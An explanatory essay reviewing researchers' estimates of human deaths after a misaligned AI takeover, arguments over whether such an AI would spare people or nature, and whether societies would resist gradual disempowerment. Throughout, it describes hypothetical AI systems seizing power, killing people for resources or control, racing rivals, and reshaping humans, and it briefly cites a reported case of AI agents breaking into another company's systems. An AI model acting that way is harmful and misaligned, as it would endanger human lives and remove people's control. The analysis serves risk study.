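In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if an AI takeover happened, about half of the people alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. He counted humanity as extinct if the takeover led to everyone's death within 300 years. He warned that the notes were low-effort and the subject very speculative.

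He gave three main reasons why people might die:

- Killing many people might help the AI take power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way might also kill many.
- Industrial expansion might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for material, at a time when the AI did not care enough to protect people from it.
- The AI might want people dead, or want to change them so much that they would effectively be dead.

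Only industrial expansion resembles a mundane route. Greenblatt thinks it would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which cuts the chance of failure to about 15%. The chance that people have adequate protection is then:

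0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 72%

That leaves 28%, which Greenblatt lowers to about 25% because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. In these cases industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, and cases where it kills everyone make up 15 of the 25 percentage points.

Those 15 points happen to equal the chance that the AI has no motive to spare people at all. Greenblatt doesn't say he got the figure this way, but the match shows how much his estimate depends on one guess. A reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at 10 to 15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%. If everything else stayed the same, industrial expansion would kill everyone in at least 85% of takeovers.

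The table gives his estimates for each cause.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill or change people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die on average, under the same condition |

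If the three causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends humanity is:

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 22%

Greenblatt rounds this up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which gives the average share killed:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 51%

All of these figures are conditional on a takeover. Someone who gave a takeover a 20% chance would put the chance of extinction at 5% from all three causes and 3% from industrial expansion. Levin doubts that so many people would die passively, because he expects them to fight back.

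Greenblatt's estimate of deaths during the takeover itself relies partly on the history of coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. One reader objected that coup leaders need a population to rule and an AI would not. Greenblatt replied that rulers who live on mineral wealth also need few of their citizens, and that an AI could often do better by building up power slowly than by carrying out a massacre that provoked a response. His reply is plausible for an AI that is winning anyway, but less so for a weaker one that people might still defeat.

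Christiano similarly estimated that a takeover had roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and he called that risk unacceptable whether the true figure was 10% or 90%. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Two months later, he told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

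### Where a slight motive could come from

An AI might care a little about people because of its training. Christiano points out that humans, the only highly intelligent creatures anyone has observed, care slightly about weaker ones. People kill cows to get something they want, but most would not kill one for no benefit. Developers train AI on the writing of people who care in this way, and they reward it for being kind, or at least for seeming kind.

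Yudkowsky replies that human kindness grew out of particular circumstances, such as the need to trade favours with neighbours and the habit of understanding others by imagining oneself in their place. He thinks a machine would be very unlikely to go through anything equivalent. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If about ten separate features of human history each made people a bit kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and AI training may contain others. He concedes that evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers continue to train AI as it becomes more capable. If that training often punished kindness, the kindness would eventually disappear.

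The single example of humans can't settle how common kindness is among possible minds, but it makes a near-zero probability of kindness hard to defend. Christiano was arguing mainly against that estimate.

Trade could also give an AI a motive to spare humans. An AI spreading through space might meet a civilisation that cared about humans and would offer something in return for their survival. It might also respect the wishes of civilisations it will never meet, if it reasoned that others who think alike would do the same for its own wishes. Or it might suspect that it was living in a simulation built to test how it treated people. Only a tiny fraction of other civilisations would need to care about humans for trade to provide a motive. Greenblatt attributes about 60% of his belief in a slight motive to trade and the other 40% to the AI's own values.

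Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store records of people's brains to sell to aliens, but he doesn't think this amounts to survival. The AI would still destroy people's bodies, and billions of years might pass before anyone ran the copies, if anyone ever did. A buyer who insisted on living humans would protect people much better, but nobody has evidence about what such buyers would want.

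A more familiar reason for an AI to spare people is that it needs them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) analyses populations of AI systems that break down and rely on people to restore them. If people mostly restore the systems that treat them well, natural selection can favour good behaviour. This protection weakens as AI systems become able to restore themselves, and a sufficiently independent AI population can keep growing while the human population declines. Once AI systems were very numerous, even well-behaved ones might not do enough to sustain the human population.

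*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also looks for conditions under which a misaligned superintelligence would not cause catastrophe. It first considers a world where people can punish the AI, then one where the AI is too strong to punish but must compete with rivals for what people produce, and finally one where it has no rivals. The worst case is an AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

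The economic principle of comparative advantage gives less reason to expect an AI to spare living things than people sometimes think. Under this principle, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky observes that this assumes both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

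### When a slight motive would not be enough

Greenblatt gives three cases in which an AI might care slightly about people and still let industrial expansion kill them.

The AI might be impatient. The figure of one part in 65 billion for the loss from a month's delay is right only if the AI values distant gains as highly as immediate ones. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, less than governments usually do when they assess public projects, it would lose about 0.08% from the same delay. It would then spare people only if it gave doing so nearly a thousandth of the weight of everything it valued, and Greenblatt gives only a 30% chance of a motive larger than a thousandth. He replies that impatient systems are less likely to attempt a takeover, because much of what they stood to gain would have lost its value before they won. That is true of a very impatient system, but one that discounted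 at 1% a year would lose only about 5% of the gain over a five-year struggle, so it would still have plenty of reason to try.

An AI might also be racing against other AI systems. If two rivals each control industry that doubles in size every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, its industry ends up half the size of the other's. If industry doubled every week, it would end up about a twentieth of the size. The pause would use up almost none of what both could eventually have, but the system that paused could lose everything. For this reason Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover. A system at war might take resources from people, or refuse to slow down for them, even if it would have preferred them to live.

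The two systems could avoid this race by pausing together, and Greenblatt counts a race as dangerous only where they can't coordinate. They might be better than human governments at checking whether the other side kept its word, but people can't verify that in advance. Soares disagrees with Christiano for a different reason. He expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead so fast that any fight over resources would be short. If he is right, whether people live depends mainly on what that one system cares about. Deaths from this kind of race would be only partly mundane, because pollution from hurried factories could kill some people as a by-product, while others could be killed for their resources in a war.

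Finally, the AI might have a slight wish to spare living things but never get round to it. People and organisations rarely act on minor, easy wishes unrelated to their other work, because even a small task takes some attention. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely to stop an AI that is already managing a vast industrial project.

Christiano also suggested that a fairly weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, or might kill people because it could not easily be sure they were harmless otherwise. An AI might also have a specific goal that people got in the way of, such as turning the Earth itself into a giant data centre. He thought people were more likely to die in any of these other ways than to be killed for their resources by a wholly indifferent AI.

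### Whether weak preferences would protect actual people

About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a billionth of them is still 20 galaxies, and a year's delay loses three or four. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI could mildly prefer a world with people to the same world without them but never give up a galaxy for their sake. The reader compared this to someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of their fruit money on apples.

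Greenblatt answered that he had a different kind of caring in mind. Most people would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain an extra galaxy, however useful the galaxy would be. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. So the motive has to be one that requires the AI to give up little, but a vague liking for humans would not be enough. The AI must treat the fact that people are already alive as a reason not to destroy them.

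Soares thinks that even a real preference about people would probably go wrong. Asked whether he would pay $5 to satisfy the wishes of all the fish in the world, he said he might, but not if the same $5 could change the fish into creatures that understood friendship. He expects an AI to similarly change humans to suit its own tastes, and he does not count an optimised imitation of humanity as survival. Christiano replied that if ordinary people tried to help another species and found that it regarded the help as no better than murder, they would try something else. The exchange changed Soares's view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a one in a thousand chance that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and distort them instead of killing them.

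*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, develops the objection. Suppose an AI devoted a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral values of the 2020s, or decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them instead, because they far outnumber humans. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and say they don't expect events to get even that far.

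In several of the examples, however, people survive. An AI that permanently froze everyone's values would cause a terrible loss of control, but not an extinction. The examples are better evidence that an AI that cared slightly about people would not give them a good future than that it would let them all die. Another page in the supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, nevertheless calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their warning to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed, they argue, but nobody would mention that while trying to knock the glass away.

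That is a good reason to leave the exceptions out of a warning, but it is not evidence that they are rare. Their confidence on that point comes from their belief that training will give an AI strange goals that include no useful concern for people. Greenblatt and Christiano dispute that belief, and neither side can yet test it on an AI powerful enough to do as it likes.

### Sparing people without sparing nature

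People need far less energy than the rest of the living world. By Yudkowsky's figures, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about 1/150,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but even if only 1% of it became food, humanity could live on less than a thousandth of the planet's sunlight.

Greenblatt therefore warns that a very small motive might not stop an AI from boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere while it kept people in shelters. The AI could build industry at full speed until it could make the shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume. He thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month. Leaving the Earth in good condition would probably delay it by less than a year, and almost certainly by less than three, since more of the growth would have to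 happen in space. He estimates that this would still reduce the AI's eventual resources by less than a billionth, but a motive just strong enough to make it save people might not be strong enough to make it save forests as well.

Scanning people's brains and running them as digital copies, known as uploads, would take even fewer resources. Greenblatt suggests that it might take about a trillionth of what the AI has. Another reader thought that an AI that cared only slightly about people would be more likely to store them digitally than to keep them alive as they are. Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources, and that a slightly kind AI would naturally avoid uploading people who would regard it as death.

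The two options lead to very different outcomes for organic life. People in shelters would need crops and would carry trillions of bacteria in their bodies, so if humans survived in the flesh, some other species would too. Uploads would need nothing organic. Because Greenblatt doesn't count consensual uploading as death, his 75% chance that humanity survives includes futures in which nobody has a living body and the oceans have boiled away. His 25% estimate covers only human extinction as he defines it, so the chance that all organic life ends could be higher.

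### A wish to conserve nature

An AI might also want to protect nature for its own sake. In a May 2024 comment on *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that some version of this goal could survive in a system that was only partly misaligned, because many people value conservation and it might be a fairly simple goal to give an AI. Preserving Earth would mean giving up only a tiny share of what such a system expected to own.

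An AI that wanted to protect nature would usually have some reason to protect people too. Cotton-Barratt described a possible exception, an AI that wanted to protect nature but could take power only by killing everyone, since people might threaten it in ways that forests and whales would not. He thought this unlikely. When plex put the chance of nature surviving an AI-caused human extinction below 0.1%, Cotton-Barratt said about 1%, partly because his own picture of the future might be wrong. He put the chance in the tens of per cent if the AI killed most people but not all, since in most of those cases the AI chooses to keep some humans alive. Greenblatt pointed out in the same discussion that survivors with even a tiny share of the world's resources could look after some nature themselves.

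Yudkowsky and Soares think the hope that an AI would spare living things is wishful thinking. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they argue that the human urge to conserve nature is patchy and that other values distort it. People campaign for pandas but let ugly species disappear unnoticed. Many would gladly wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and with better technology might redesign the flies whose larvae eat living animals. An AI with a similar urge would have its own ideas about which parts of nature needed correcting, and these might include humans.

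This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes an AI would preserve people as they are, but a much smaller one for the survival of life. Humans have interfered with nature more than any other species, and a world without malaria mosquitoes would still be full of insects. An AI could edit thousands of species and still leave abundant life on Earth. The greater danger is that it would be satisfied with too little, such as a few parks under glass, a vault of frozen seeds, or a digital record of every genome.

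*Epistle to the Successor*, an appeal addressed to a future AI, gives a reason to keep living things and not only a record of them. An AI that expects to learn a great deal can't yet know what it will later find useful, and an ecosystem is easier to keep than to rebuild. This reason requires no affection for living things, but it weakens once the AI has learned all it expects to learn from them. It is also a better argument for keeping a large sample than for keeping the whole planet.

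## Whether people would notice a slow decline and stop it

An AI's goodwill matters less if people can stop a slow decline themselves. Replacing the world's workers and building over its farmland would take years or decades, and in that time people could vote, strike, sue, or wreck the machines. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives this time to respond as a reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment than about a sudden takeover. He expects people to understand the problem much better once it has begun and to have powerful AI to help them solve it. People would also have a very strong incentive to act if everyone were losing power.

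### What the gradual scenarios leave out

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the fullest case that societies would resist in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating risks, describe many feedback loops in which one harm worsens another. Jedlička objects that these loops all run in the same direction, while societies also have loops that counteract harm, as when unemployment creates a protest party that then taxes the machines. He thinks the gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who briefly mention revolt and expect automated security forces to contain it.

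Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, meaning that people act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. Customers who believe a sound bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs might oppose it politically, even if the layoffs had another cause. But beliefs can also speed up automation. A government that expects its rivals to automate their armies has a reason to automate its own.

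People also organise. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. The government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. The Swing rioters had more lasting success, because many farmers were slow to bring the threshing machines back, but neither movement stopped industrialisation. Jedlička thinks workers displaced by AI may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. He also expects a countermovement of "AI-loyalists", people whose jobs and investments depend on AI and who would defend it.

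Early decisions can be very hard to reverse, which economists call lock-in. In 1846, Parliament's Gauge Act required one track width on most new passenger railways in Britain, and the main lines still use it. Jedlička expects early choices about how companies train and release AI to have similarly lasting effects. Of all his mechanisms, this one best supports the pessimists' case, because a society that had rebuilt its farms, power stations and hospitals around machines would find it very hard to do without them.

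Countries also adopt technologies differently. Jedlička gives current examples, such as the European Union's stricter AI laws and China's tight state control. Nuclear power is a historical example. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from it, while Italians voted against it after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all their reactors by 1990. These differences would make it harder for an economic decline to starve people everywhere, but they wouldn't protect anyone from waste heat or poisoned air, which cross borders.

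The last group of mechanisms is psychological. People can easily become attached to machines. In the 1960s, users confided in ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and Jedlička cites a recent experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people also tend to resist when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853. Tens of thousands of people marched against the policy in Leicester in 1885, and in 1898 Parliament let parents refuse on grounds of conscience. If AI systems ran people's daily lives, some would defend the systems and others would rebel, even if the systems were doing them good.

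### The social singularity

In debates about AI, the "singularity" usually means the point when AI starts improving so fast that society changes beyond recognition. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect that point to arrive. This change could come years before the technical breakthrough, or without one. Ordinary protest doesn't qualify, because the response has to be strong enough to redirect how companies build AI, how people use it or how governments control it. If warnings like Coxon's led governments to halt the training of larger models, that would be a social singularity even though nobody had built a superintelligence, and the warnings would have prevented what they predicted.

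Jedlička doesn't claim such a response would succeed. A government might crush a revolt and become stronger, or people might ignore the warnings. He accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may simply have been lucky.

His argument makes an unopposed decline look unlikely, but a decline with strikes and riots could still have the same outcome. His historical examples also come from societies that needed human workers and soldiers. Machine-breakers were defeated, but their grandchildren won the vote and legal trade unions, partly because factories could not run without workers.

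### Whether people facing ruin would fight

In his reply to Greenblatt's notes on deaths from an AI takeover, John Clark Levin says he thinks there are few futures in which industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity and the rest survive. Greenblatt's estimates allow for many. Levin expects that people who saw the oceans were about to boil would fight desperately, and either they would defeat the AI early or it would set out to exterminate them. For billions to die as a by-product while the rest lived on, the AI would have to care enough about people to avoid exterminating them but too little to avoid killing billions by accident.

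Levin adds that defences often hold for a while and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic fairly low until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians until it loses. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though by his account about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

He gives a 29% chance that humanity dies out or survives only as a tiny group in zoo-like conditions. He gives 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing fewer than 1%. He also says that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. One can reproduce that figure by assuming that every takeover falls into the first two groups and that the second group loses half its people:

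(29 + 8 × 0.5) ÷ 37 ≈ 89%

On that reading, nearly all the futures with few deaths are ones where no takeover succeeds. Levin's figures therefore imply that people have a good chance of preventing a takeover but would be very unlikely to survive one.

His argument is strongest where people can see what is about to kill them. The cause of rising bread prices is much harder to see than boiling oceans, and starving people often don't fight. In the Bengal famine of 1943, between two and three million people died, largely because the price of rice had risen far beyond what rural labourers earned. Some died near shops that still had food, and observers remarked on how few tried to seize it. This closely resembles the scenario in which solar panels outbid wheat. However, the famine mostly killed the poor, and a decline that threatened everyone would also meet resistance from people with money, weapons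 and political connections.

Resistance could also turn a mundane route to extinction into a violent one. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the machines kill only the violent protesters, but if a war over farmland killed most of humanity, the deaths would no longer be a by-product of industry. If Levin is right, extinction by ordinary means becomes less likely, but extinction in general may not. It could even become more likely, because an AI at war has a reason to hunt down remote survivors, while an AI that was indifferent to people and only running its industry might leave them alone.

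### Whether people would still have the means to resist

Kulveit and colleagues reply that people become less able to resist as machines replace them. A strike works because the employer loses output, so it would achieve nothing if machines already did the strikers' work. Taxpayers and public opinion would also lose influence as the state came to rely less on people.

Voting doesn't depend so directly on work. Pensioners produce little, yet democratic governments take great care not to offend them. But those governments still depend on working people, who expect to be pensioners one day. According to Qureshi's summary of her view, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, worries that a small elite with very powerful AI could leave laws, elections and the right to strike in place on paper but no longer be restrained by them.

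People would also have the least reason to resist while they still had the power to. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that once machines are better at surgery, putting a human surgeon in charge will look as irresponsible as letting a visiting child operate. A patient who chose the machine would be making the right decision. But people would lose influence through millions of similar decisions in every occupation, none of which would be worth protesting on its own.

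Some evidence suggests that people like interactions that could weaken their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. In some, people asked Claude to write romantic messages and appeared to send them unchanged. The most common severe problem, the risk of false beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average.

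Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also found that risky conversations became more common among those that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in who submitted ratings. The study shows that people can approve of a harmful step when they take it. It doesn't measure whether they lose influence over an economy or a state, and most people who ask a chatbot what to text a partner can still vote and strike.

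Davidson also tries to imagine the most convincing version of the view he rejects. In his version, people come to prefer AI systems that play down what humanity is losing. A few still want truthful ones, but everyone else denies that these are more truthful and treats their warnings as an attack. People then have the information they need to resist, but don't want to believe it.

### Whether loyal AI could help people resist

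AI could also make resistance easier. If everyone had a loyal AI assistant that they could always correct or switch off, it could explain how a new law would reduce their influence, find others with the same complaint and help them organise. Duvenaud considers advice from loyal AI the biggest reason for hope.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit answers that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford far more computing power for them. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but those lawyers are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. A cheap assistant would have much less chance against the best system a company could buy. A company's systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal assistants would represent people who wanted different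 things. Kulveit still thinks people would be better off with such assistants, but that people would also need a state that works to keep its citizens powerful.

One reader of the post proposed a vast parliament in which the government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI representative. This would stop the rich from buying better representation only if the government also banned stronger private systems and kept the parliament going after the government no longer needed its citizens. Duvenaud doubts that a government would let people use AI to organise an effective protest against it. He expects the authorities to have AI that does whatever they say while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

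Davidson is more hopeful about coordination because the leaders of a few countries and AI companies control most of what matters, so only a few dozen people would need to agree. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cheating less attractive, and truthful AI could warn them that they were about to lose everything. Duvenaud replies that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as may have happened before the First World War. Nobody knows whether advanced AI would make such agreements easier. Kulveit's research group began experiments in which AI systems bargained with one another, but had to cut the experiments back almost to nothing because it lacked money.

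### Opposition in 2026

The American public has noticed AI. In a late-September survey of 2,140 US adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

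These results count against the idea that people would drift into disempowerment without noticing. They don't show what people would give up to prevent it, and people who are uneasy have no obvious way to act on it politically. In the same survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or issue in the November elections. Some voters therefore already rely on AI when deciding how to vote, even though voting is their main means of controlling it.

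Local campaigns against data centres are more relevant to a slow decline, because they oppose machines' use of land and electricity. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same period. These campaigns show that people without much money can obstruct very rich companies.

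But the $130 billion combines projects that opponents stopped with projects that may only be delayed, and a company refused permission in one county can apply in another. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* cites an estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 might miss its opening date. It attributes the delays to power shortages and permit difficulties as well as organised opposition, so delays alone do not show that resistance works.

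Public bodies have acted too. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California sued in November over an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI*. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

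These responses show that institutions can react within months to a harm with an identifiable victim. It is much harder to sue over job losses spread across thousands of firms. The school bans keep some children away from AI but don't stop their parents' employers from replacing workers with it.

The new state laws focus on dangerous models. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act*. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. Such laws could help people detect misaligned AI, but gradual disempowerment could continue even if every company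 complied.

### Attempts to slow AI down

Some AI companies have called for a slowdown. In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in their reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the length of the delay. The estimate comes from a model rather than observation and concerns one company acting alone. It suggests that a single developer can do little to slow the field, but it doesn't show that a joint pause would fail.

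A joint pause faces legal and political obstacles. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Ortutay and Sanders of the Associated Press report that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect formed an illegal agreement between competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. The allegation may be false, and governments can change competition law or impose a pause themselves. But the case shows how rules that normally protect consumers could make a slowdown harder. Ortutay and Sanders also report that President Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, which is the kind of competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

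Meanwhile, AI computing capacity has continued to grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. The figures don't link the slower growth to public opposition. They show that opposition had not stopped the expansion by mid-2026, but not what people would do if unemployment or food prices rose sharply. Most Americans still had jobs and enough to eat, so the country had not yet faced the conditions under which Levin expects people to fight.

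### Ozone and greenhouse gases

People have stopped a slow global harm before. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which every country has since joined. Production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

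Efforts to limit greenhouse gas emissions have gone much worse. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. A decade ago, scientists projected between 3 and 4°C of warming by 2100, and cheap solar power and new policies have since lowered that projection to somewhat under 3°C. But the harm has still grown, even though people understood the danger and had decades to respond.

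Both cases had scientific warnings and international treaties, so these can't explain the difference. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported controls once it expected to sell substitutes. Few people noticed when their refrigerators began to use a different gas. The CFC treaty restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. But fossil fuels powered nearly the whole economy, and for decades the alternatives cost more. A country that cut its emissions paid for the cut itself but shared the benefit with everyone, including its rivals.

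AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make the most advanced chips and models, so governments would know whom to regulate. In most other respects it is closer to fossil fuels. Businesses throughout the economy want cheap machine labour, and a government that restricts it may fall behind one that doesn't. There is also no obvious substitute, because employers want AI for the same reason it displaces people: it can do their work for less.

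Kulveit and colleagues worry most that AI could take away people's influence over their governments, a difficulty neither precedent includes. CFCs and carbon dioxide did not take away anyone's job, vote or ability to strike, so a government that rejected a carbon tax in 1996 could still pass one thirty years later. If people waited that long to restrict AI, their government might no longer need to listen to them.
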